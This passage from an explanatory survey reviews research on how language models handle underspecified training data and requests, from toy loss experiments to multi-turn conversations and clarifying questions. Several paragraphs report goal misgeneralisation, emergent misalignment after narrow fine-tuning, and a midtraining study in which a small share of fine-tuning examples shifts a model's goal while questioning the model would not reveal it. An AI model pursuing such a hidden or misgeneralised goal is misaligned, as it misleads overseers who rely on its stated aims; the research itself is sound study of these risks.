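Reizinger and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on this language. Of the 256 eight-letter prompts, 251 cannot begin a valid string. They measured how often a model completed these prompts so that the full string had equal numbers of a's and b's. For comparison, they gave two other versions of the model extra training on such prompts, one with completions that broke the equal-numbers rule and one with completions that kept it.

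| Training | Held-out loss | Impossible prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With extra examples that break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra examples that keep the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The gaps between these losses are about as large as the variation between seeds. The two altered versions show that either behaviour is compatible with the loss, but they do not show that ordinary training would ever produce them. The 43.7% is an average over 20 seeds, whose results ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%, so none came near either extreme. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this result to inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

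Few prompts are strictly impossible in real text, so the approximate form matters more in practice. Suppose one prompt in a million is of a certain type, and a model's expected loss on it is 5 nats above the minimum. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the prompt has a single right reply, the model gives that reply a probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, and almost always fails. Yet its average loss rises by only 5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005 nats. In the toy experiment, the standard deviation of the loss between ordinary seeds was 0.0011, more than 200 times as large. The failure becomes visible if users send such prompts far more often than they appear in the training text.

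Reizinger and colleagues prove that models with nearly equal loss can differ in their ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, known as in-context learning. They start from a model that has this ability and alter it only on prompts with exactly $n$ examples, where they raise the probability of the second most likely answer just above that of the most likely one. Such prompts become exponentially rarer as $n$ grows. With a large enough $n$, the altered model's loss is therefore as close to the original's as desired, but its top answer on these prompts is wrong. The proof builds a separate model for each $n$, so it doesn't show that a model could lose the ability altogether with almost no increase in loss.

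### Prompts whose examples fit two rules

The examples in a prompt can leave a rule ambiguous, just as training data can. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiBench, a test in which models label sentences X or Y. If a sentence about an animal outdoors is labeled X and one about a person indoors is labeled Y, X could stand for animals or for outdoor places. The two readings give different labels to "The researcher is in the meadow".

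When the models were given two examples and an instruction that didn't state the rule, they showed no clear preference for either reading. Many got about half of the labels right, as they would by choosing at random. People did much the same, except when the correct label depended on whether a sentence contained a negation, such as "may not". In that case they got every label right without being told the rule. The competing feature in those sentences was a proper noun, which people apparently find less noticeable than negation.

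In Tamkin and colleagues' tests with up to 20 examples, which almost always settle the rule, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants but well short of an ideal learner, which makes no mistakes once the examples rule out one of the readings. An older OpenAI model, davinci, which had no training on human feedback, did much worse. Fine-tuning davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks brought it level with text-davinci-002 on the other two. Fine-tuning on prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so the gain seems to have come from the ambiguity itself. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may favour particular readings more strongly.

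### Fine-tuning data that fit two goals

The same examples may lead a model to follow one rule when it is fine-tuned on them and another when they appear in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information both ways and found that they can generalise more flexibly from the prompt than from fine-tuning.

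Fine-tuning can also fail to determine which goal a model learns. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training as well as the intended one does, then pursues that goal competently even when the two conflict. For example, if every reply that pleased users in training was also short, a model could have learned either to please users or to be brief. The difference would show only when a request needed a long answer.

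Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that earlier training can determine which of two such goals a model learns. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a liking for affordable things or a liking for American things would explain these preferences. Before the fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that gave affordability as the explanation, and the other on documents that gave a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

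*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly a choice of this kind holds. Its models choose one of five ships for a trading run, either by taking the cheapest crew (the Coin goal) or by following a charter of seven clauses (the Charter goal). The researchers trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, their largest model, on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers with one goal or the other. They then fine-tuned these versions on 8,192 examples in which both goals lead to the same ship. When the goals later conflicted, the version trained on Charter documents followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on Coin documents took the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

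When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite goal, the rate of Charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in one model, and the rate of Coin choices fell from 92% to 46% in the other. When asked in ordinary conversation, however, the two Charter models endorsed the charter about equally often, so questioning a model about its goal would not have revealed the change.

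The training method mattered too. Baines and colleagues trained another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on the same ambiguous task, using reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning examples. When answering without reasoning first, all versions of the model came to favour profit by a small majority, whether or not they had trained on the Charter documents.

### Whether large models converge anyway

This theory describes which models the loss permits, but training doesn't pick among them at random. Large language models have similar architectures and training methods and learn from much of the same text. Their shared inductive biases might therefore lead them to the same behaviour even where the loss doesn't require it.

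Some evidence supports this objection. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds of a small language model and finds their large-scale internal structure strikingly similar, with some differences in how it developed. Emergent misalignment is further evidence. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as risky financial advice, makes it harmful on unrelated subjects, even though a model that gave bad advice only about money would seem to fit the same data.

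In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on financial advice with different learning rate schedules, looking for a solution that behaved better on other subjects at a similar or lower loss. No run clearly did, though the search could have missed one, since the learning rate is only one of many things to vary. They also cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. Convergence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the financial-advice runs converged on being harmful.

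The most direct way to test the objection is to pretrain the same model many times. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed, except in two of the largest runs, whose loss had spiked during training. Individual answers varied much more. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was about 0.5 at the end of training. On questions with four equally popular options, two runs with a kappa of 0.5 would give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

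On tests where each question has one right answer, better models will agree more because they make fewer mistakes. Two models that each get 95% of the answers right must agree on at least 90% of the questions. But when a prompt has many right answers, such as "Name a bridge in Paris", two models can both be right every time and never name the same bridge.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia seeds at each size. Early in training, the seeds' predictions diverged sharply, even as each seed got better at predicting text. After about 2,000 of the 143,000 steps, the seeds of the larger models slowly converged again, but those of the smallest never did. Predictions for rare words ended further apart than before training began. One of the five seeds at the largest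 size was an outlier, and *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) also finds that it is far from most of the others. Typical runs of that size may therefore differ less than the average across all five.

The trend with size favours the objection, but the pattern across words fits the theory's prediction that models converge where training text is plentiful and can still differ elsewhere. The models people use now are also far larger than 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs with 7 billion parameters, but the developers had not released those models.

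Even if larger models do converge across seeds, that would apply only to models trained with the same pipeline. Li et al. and Baines et al. each kept the architecture and fine-tuning data the same and produced different behaviour by changing the documents the models were trained on before fine-tuning. Developers use different documents and change their pipelines between versions, so behaviour that their tests don't cover can shift when they update a model.

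## Experiments that withhold part of the request

Researchers can study how a model fills gaps in a request by creating the gaps on purpose. They start with a complete task that has an answer key, such as a description of a program with tests for the code, and remove some information from the request. They then score the model's outputs for both versions against the original key. If "How long is the Pont Neuf?" became "How long is the bridge?", only the length of the Pont Neuf would count as correct. The drop in score measures how often the model's guesses differ from what one particular person wanted, whether or not those guesses were reasonable.

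### Requirements missing from a prompt

Developers who build a product on a language model usually write one prompt, which the software sends with every user's message. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle requirements that such a prompt omits. They wrote 20 requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). For example, travel advice should warn about the weather. They drew the requirements from published prompts, possible failures suggested by GPT-4o, and mistakes in smaller models' outputs.

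Each test prompt included 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. A script or an LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs) then checked every output against all 20. The LLM judges' results matched human checks 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, the models (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini) met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. On average, though, leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy on it by 22.6%, and in the worst case by 93.1%. The share of unstated requirements that the models almost always met was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as the weather warning, which apply only to some inputs. The share was 65.2% for requirements that came from existing prompts, so developers often spell out things a model would have done anyway.

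Switching to a newer version of a model is also more likely to cause a large drop in accuracy on unstated requirements than on stated ones. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. This comparison is fairer than most in this area because it applies the same check before and after the update. A developer whose product depended on skimmable text would have noticed the change, even if nobody could have expected the model to meet that unstated requirement.

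Stating every requirement, which seems the obvious remedy, can make models less accurate at following them. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models followed it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements in the prompt, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Some requirements conflict, but accuracy also fell on others with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples", for instance, fell by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues had more success with a search procedure that chose which requirements to state. It raised the Llama model's accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow long lists more accurately.

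A requirement stayed on the list if at least one of three annotators thought it important. The 22.6% therefore includes unmet requirements that the other two might not have wanted.

### Programs that agree on the wrong reading

If a request has several readings, one might expect a model to choose different ones when someone sends the request repeatedly. Several methods for detecting unclear requests rely on this, and so do uncertainty measures such as semantic entropy. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the assumption on code, where it is possible to compare two answers by running them. Their procedure has four steps:

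1. Give the model a description and sample up to ten programs.
2. Run each program on the same set of inputs.
3. Put two programs in the same semantic cluster if their outputs match on every input, however differently the code is written.
4. If all ten programs fall in one cluster, count the task as a semantic collapse. If none of them passes the benchmark's tests either, the collapse is "detrimental".

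One task in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the tests require the largest whole number. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "a", the programs would return 7.5, but the correct answer under the tests is 3. Comparing the sampled programs would show no disagreement between them. Nobody had altered the task description, so the omission was already in the benchmark.

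For the main experiment, Richter and Papadakis used versions of 378 MBPP tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or self-contradictory. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. On average, the samples disagreed more for the altered tasks than for the originals. Even so, detrimental collapse occurred on 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration, compared with 10% to 11% of the originals (or up to 16%, by another figure in the paper).

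Ten samples are too few to establish that a model never chooses another reading. If the model chooses another reading with probability $\varepsilon$, all ten samples miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{10}$, which is 0.35 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With 25 samples, the share of ambiguous tasks on which Qwen3-32B produced a single cluster fell from 73.0% to 23.8%, while for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell only from 59.8% to 52.6%. Ruling out a reading that appears at least 1% of the time, with 95% confidence, takes about 300 samples per task. For Claude, one pass through MBPP with that many samples would have cost about $391, compared with $13 for ten samples per task.

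Preference training could produce this kind of agreement by magnifying a slight majority for one reading, but the experiment didn't compare models before and after such training, so it doesn't establish the cause.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated a system that asks clarifying questions when its samples disagree. GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten programs, and if they fell into more than one cluster, it asked a question about the difference. A second language model, which knew the intended program, played the user and answered. The process repeated until the samples agreed.

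| Task set | Success on original (%) | Success on altered version (%) | After questions (%) | Wrong without asking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 75.8 | 36.4 | 51.3 | 23.0 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 75.8 | 32.7 | 51.3 | 32.3 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 75.8 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 49.7 |
| HumanEval | 84.1 | 71.4 | 82.9 | 11.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.1 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 31.9 |

On the ambiguous tasks, asking questions raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still 24.5 points below the rate for the original descriptions. For 23.0% of the tasks, the system never asked anything, because all ten programs gave the same wrong answer. When it asked, it asked about a difference among its own programs, which could be irrelevant. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they handle an empty list, the system asks about empty lists.

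By the end of this process, all ten programs agreed on a wrong answer for 48.7% of the ambiguous tasks. This figure is the failure rate, because the system stops asking questions only when the programs agree, so every task it completes ends in agreement on either a right or a wrong answer. It does not show that questions made collapse worse. A system that looked for gaps in the description itself might do better than one that asks only when its programs differ, and experiments with agents that may ask for missing information test this more directly.

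The results for LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, need a different explanation. Removing information lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate by only 2.9 points. With the full descriptions, the three models' rates of detrimental collapse were already between 18% and 32%, and with information removed they were 0.92 to 1.00 times as high. Because collapse was at least as common with the full descriptions, missing information can't have caused it. More likely, the problems are hard enough that a model makes the same mistake each time. The altered descriptions in both LiveCodeBench and HumanEval also keep example inputs and outputs, which can reveal some of the removed information. Some of the collapse on MBPP also has nothing to do with missing information, so only the increase over the original rate is evidence about underspecification.

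### Instructions spread over several turns

People often add details as a conversation goes on. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by withholding information at first and supplying it later. One of their arithmetic problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and then adds one fact per message. A model that has been told how fast Jay works and how many snowballs he needs, but not that they melt, might answer three hours. It then has to change its answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

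Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on about 600 instructions covering six tasks, running each instruction ten times. They compared three versions of each instruction: the original, its facts listed in one message, and the same facts spread over several messages. Scores on the list version, which controlled for the effect of rewording, averaged 95.1% of those on the original, whereas spreading the facts over several messages lowered scores by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries.

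Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, the researchers compared a good run (the 90th percentile of ten scores) with a bad one (the 10th). When the facts arrived over several turns, the score of a good run fell by about 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The gap stayed at around 30 points even with the temperature set to zero, because a small early difference in wording could still change the course of the conversation.

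The original answer key is fairer here than in experiments that never supply the missing details, because the last message completes the request. The scoring was also generous to the models. In the final version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could answer after every message and receive credit for its best attempt, but had only one try in the single-message versions.

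Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but dispute the explanation. They argue that an early guess is a sensible response to an incomplete request, because training rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasion. They blame the drop on the simulated user, who never objects to a wrong assumption. When Jay's friend hears "three hours" and only adds that snowballs melt, a model may take this as acceptance of its earlier answer. Liu and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by having another model rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction, without retraining the model that did the task.

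This explanation accounts for only part of the loss. Laban and colleagues had already tried adding a last message that told the model its earlier answers were wrong and listed every fact again. Across four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when given the same list with no conversation before it. The last message gave the model the full request, so the earlier turns must have lowered the score in some other way. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't separate the two causes, because the rewritten instruction both clarifies the request and removes the wrong answers from the model's input.

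Training can reduce the problem, at least in small models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7% after it was trained to wait for the complete request before answering.

### Retests on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

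A different design gives a more encouraging picture for some tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, distinguished between a user who reveals details gradually and one who changes the task partway through. In both cases the final message leaves the user wanting exactly what the original problem asked for, and only the model's last answer counts. These are the results for GPT-5.5, with two such changes per conversation:

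| Task | Everything at once (%) | Details revealed gradually (%) | Task changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 99.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 |
| Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | 80.0 | 76.0 | 65.0 |
| Web-style research (BrowseComp+) | 65.0 | 46.0 | 62.0 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 86.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |

Gradual revelation lowered GPT-5.5's arithmetic score by only 3 points, compared with 21 for GPT-4.1 on problems from the same source in the earlier study. The new design used shorter conversations, but that probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o became much less reliable even when they split an instruction into just two parts. The large drop on research questions is harder to interpret, because the score was 46% with gradual revelation alone but 57% when the conversation also included revised details and changes of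 task. The software figures come from only 50 problems, so the fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three problems.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the split design to questions whose answers require combining several facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Ten models, mostly small or open but including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 17% on average when they answered from memory. When a search system supplied documents at each turn, the average loss was 11.7%. For some search systems, much of this loss appeared even when all the clues came in one message, because the reworded clues made worse search queries than the original question. Without the single-message comparison, this failure of search would look like a failure to follow the conversation.

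These losses are smaller than 39% even though most of the models are not especially strong, so the type of task seems to matter. Laban and colleagues expected short factual answers to hold up better than programs or long texts, because each new detail can force a model to revise all of a longer answer. They found no clear drop for translation, where each message added two sentences to translate.

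### Prompts that never state the task

A prompt can even leave out the question itself. In tests of text classification, researchers have often given a model a film review and compared the probabilities it assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Small changes to such prompts can change accuracy a great deal, a problem known as prompt sensitivity.

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) attribute a good part of this sensitivity to what the prompts leave out. They wrote ten minimal prompts and ten full ones for each of seven datasets. The full prompts included instructions and the labels to choose from. On the multiple-choice datasets, accuracy varied by 2% to 3% on average across the full prompts and by 20% to 30% across the minimal ones. Average accuracy was only about 3% higher with the full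 prompts, so the main benefit was that the exact wording mattered less.

One possible reason is that, after a minimal prompt, Llama-3.1-8B often gave the label words probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$, because it predicted more of the review rather than a verdict on it. The test still picks the label with the higher probability, even if both are negligible. A slight change of wording can then reverse the order, even if the model would classify the review the same way when asked. Adding two examples per label helped most consistently, since examples show what the task is even without an instruction.

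Fuller instructions didn't always help. On AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story, every model did worse with them when scored by comparing label probabilities. Two of the Llama models also did worse on other classification sets. All the models were small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and many of the poor results came from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. The study also rewrote whole prompts, so its results don't show how much sensitivity to spacing or punctuation would remain once the task is clear. Other researchers have found that wording has large effects even when prompts are well specified. When a model appears fragile on a benchmark, it is still worth checking whether the prompts made the task clear.

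### When the hidden answer is one of several

Experiments that never restore the missing information have the same problem as the question about the bridge, because the answer key has one answer and the request now permits others. The contradictory MBPP tasks are the clearest case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79.7% of the original tasks but 12.9% of the contradictory versions. If it had followed each of two conflicting requirements half the time, it would have solved about 40%. It seems to have usually followed the requirement that the tests don't check, and nothing in the description shows that this was the wrong choice.

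A low score on an altered task can therefore reflect poor judgment or bad luck. Giving programmers the same descriptions would help separate the two. If they also matched the hidden tests on only 44% of the ambiguous tasks, as Claude did, there would be little reason to fault the model for its guesses, though it might still be at fault for not mentioning that it had guessed.

The gaps researchers create may not resemble the ones users leave, because a researcher can delete a detail that no sensible person would omit. Users also leave out things they haven't thought of, which no answer key covers. Richter and Papadakis acknowledge that their artificial gaps may not be representative, although they found a dozen similar flaws in MBPP's original descriptions.

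The simulated conversations could overstate or understate the problem in real use. Laban and colleagues think their results understate it, because real users misunderstand things, get frustrated and may never supply all the details. But real users can say "no, that's wrong" after the first bad answer, which would save some conversations that the simulation counts as failures. Neither the 39% drop nor the smaller drops in later tests should be read as an estimate of how often ordinary conversations fail.

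These objections apply less to the evidence on agreement between samples, because programs can be clustered by behaviour without deciding which reading of the task is right. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved identically on the test inputs. A user who ran one of those requests ten times would have seen no sign that the description was underspecified, whether or not the programs did what the user wanted.

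## Whether models ask or guess, in experiments and in real use

A model that notices a gap in a request can either ask about it or guess. Asking is worthwhile when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the interruption:

$$p \times C > q$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the guess is wrong, $C$ is the loss from a wrong guess and $q$ is the loss from asking the question. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong reading, which would waste 20 minutes. Guessing wastes 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average, so the model should ask if a question would take less than 6 minutes of the user's time. The threshold is also 6 minutes for a 1% chance of deleting files that would take ten hours to replace.

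The rule assumes that the user's answer will resolve the doubt. If users can answer only half of such questions, asking saves 3 minutes on average, so a question that takes 4 minutes isn't worth asking. Stating an assumption and carrying on can lower $C$, because the user may correct a wrong assumption early.

### Long tasks with a detail removed

Questions are cheap in an ordinary chat because the user is already there. An agent, which works through a task by using software tools, may run for a long time while the user does something else. *LHAW*, which Scale AI released in February 2026, tests whether agents ask for information they need. It draws on three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using a range of software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). The researchers kept tasks on which agents did reasonably well with full instructions, then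 created gaps in three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Flash divided each instruction into pieces of information, such as a goal or a file's location. It scored how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one.
2. It deleted one or two pieces, and the scores helped to pick out those that mattered most and were hardest to guess. One payroll task lost the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings.
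3. Agents attempted each shortened task several times, and the researchers classified it by the results.

A task is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if some attempts succeed but the outcomes vary, and "benign" if every attempt succeeds. The researchers discarded a shortened task if the agents all gave the same answer and that answer satisfied the new wording. For example, "Find me all users" leaves nothing to guess, even if the original task asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

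Of the final 285 tasks, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign. The researchers chose roughly these proportions, so they don't indicate how often gaps matter in practice. In the main test, agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the full instruction but answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

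| Benchmark and model | Full instruction | Gap, cannot ask | Gap, can ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5 | 31.8 | 38.9 | 48 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 | 87 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |

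Many of the tasks were selected because agents failed them, so some of the drop between the first two columns was guaranteed. How much the success rate recovers when a model can ask is more informative. On the outcome-critical tasks from MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 14% to 76% when it could ask. On the benign ones it fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of two tasks.

On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked questions and did no better when it could. But without asking, it solved 45% of the outcome-critical tasks, while GPT-5.2 solved none, so whether missing information is critical depends partly on the agent. GPT-5.2's 91% doesn't mean that it worked better from incomplete instructions, because the 100 shortened tasks come from only 75 originals, so some originals count more than once.

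*LHAW* also varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user. Across 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, it asked 124 questions when the prompt described the user as a busy executive, 186 when the prompt didn't describe the user, and 266 when it described the user as waiting to help. Being able to ask raised its score for partial progress by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 points respectively. Going from 124 to 186 questions therefore added 6.6 points, but the next 80 questions added only 2.3. The best condition depends on the value of the user's time, which *LHAW* doesn't specify.

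Benchmarks that score only the final result give agents little reason to ask. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues point out in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent gets the same score for a lucky guess as it would for asking.

### Asking too little, and asking badly

In *LHAW*, an LLM judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. For Gemini 3 Flash, the more common problem was failing to ask about something important, which happened in 31% of the attempts in which it asked questions. Across all the models, the most common fault was packing several questions into one.

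Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Turning Intent into Specifications*, found a similar split with SpecBench, which tests how well agents work out what a user wants before they build any software. It has 50 projects and 48 simulated users with different priorities. Each project has 80 multiple-choice design questions, and the user's own choices serve as the answer key. Questions on which the user has no preference don't count. The agent sees a brief request and a record of the user's past conversations, asks a limited number of questions, and then predicts the user's choices.

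Gemini CLI stopped asking early and got many of the choices wrong, even though its instructions told it to continue unless it was confident. Claude Code and Cursor CLI often asked as many questions as they were allowed, but the extra ones helped little and sometimes led to a worse specification. Some questions also went to users who couldn't answer them. For example, a user asked about an automated system for testing and releasing code might reply, "I don't think I use any of those things."

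Wang and colleagues propose an agent that uses past conversations to build three simulated copies of the user and asks them about each design choice first. It asks the real user only when the copies don't settle the choice with confidence. The user has fewer questions to answer, but a preference from an old project may not apply to the new one.

In some cases, asking questions lowers the score. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) tested agents that question a simulated developer before a model writes a formal specification of a program. When up to ten questions were allowed, a configuration that used Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded less often on its first attempt. Assigning the search for gaps to a separate agent may help. *Ask or Assume* tested this approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on software repairs with incomplete instructions. The system with a separate agent solved 69.4% of the tasks, significantly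 more than a single agent doing both jobs.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

A system can also decide whether to ask from the probabilities a model gives to different actions. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 1,000 pairs of instructions for a kitchen robot. In one pair, the clear version tells the robot to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous version says only "a mug", although the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one.

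The main technique they tested is conformal prediction, which keeps a set of options that includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Take 100 example tasks with known answers and record the probability the model gave to each right action.
2. Use the tenth-lowest of these probabilities as a cutoff. Suppose it is 0.2.
3. For a new task, keep every action with a probability of at least 0.2.
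4. If one action remains, carry it out. If several remain, ask the user.

If the ceramic mug gets 0.55 and the glass mug 0.40, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the ceramic mug gets 0.95, the robot pours the coffee without asking.

Ivanova and colleagues tried three versions of the technique with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In most cases the robot either never asked or always asked. With GPT-4, the set was larger for the ambiguous instruction than for its clear counterpart in only 15% to 20% of pairs, and the best result for any model was 44%. (The paper's results table doesn't support the statement in its text that most methods were below 10%.) A simpler method, which has the model label its chosen action "certain" or "uncertain", identified the intended action more accurately in most cases.

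Overconfidence is the likely reason. The GPT models in particular gave one action a much higher probability than the rest, so only that action passed the cutoff. The 90% guarantee still holds, because it requires only that the set include the right action in 90% of tasks overall. A robot that gets the clear tasks right could meet it without asking about many of the ambiguous ones.

More than half of the ambiguous instructions in AmbiK also don't require the robot to ask about preferences. They depend on common sense or safety, such as knowing that toast needs a toaster, and the robot should usually work out the answer itself. A method that considers only the number of plausible actions can't distinguish these cases from those that depend on a preference, such as which mug to use. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may distribute their probabilities differently.

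### Signals of missing information inside the model

A model might detect that information is missing even when it answers anyway. Researchers look for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether the request can be answered.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested how well probes work on new datasets in six open models. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so chance is 0.5. Probes trained on one set of maths problems with missing quantities scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another set, and probes trained on passages that lacked the answer scored 0.77 to 0.90 on other passages. Transfer between maths and passages was much less reliable. Using activations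 from one particular layer, scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.94 depending on the model and datasets.

The probes did worse in conversations where the user reveals one fact per message. In three of the four models tested, probes trained on single questions scored only 0.20 to 0.55 on the middle and later layers, where they normally work best. Using them to decide when to stop asking would have ended the questions a turn or two too early in most conversations. Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages reached 0.91. The activations therefore contain the information, but perhaps no more of it than the text does.

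Kamiński and colleagues then used a probe to determine when the model should ask a clarifying question, which a simulated user answered. They compared this with a perfect detector of missing information and with a method that restated all the user's messages before the final answer. The table gives the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

| Model | No intervention | Probe | Perfect detector | Restating |
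|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 83.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 59.8 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 82.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 50.6 | 58.4 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81.1 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 85.6 |

Better detection would add little, since the perfect detector beat the probe by at most 8 points. Timing still matters, because asking equally often at random moments did 14 to 28 points worse than the probe. The larger problem seems to be that these models make poor use of the answers they get.

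Adjusting a model's activations can also change its behaviour. In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) summarised the geometric shape of the activations in seven numbers. A classifier using these numbers scored 78.6 out of 100 at separating ambiguous from clear questions, but only 39.4 at sorting questions into the nine categories of CLAMBER, another test set. When the activations were adjusted, models declined to answer or asked for clarification 51% of the time, up from 27%, which is an improvement only if they still answer clear questions directly.

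### Answering several readings at once

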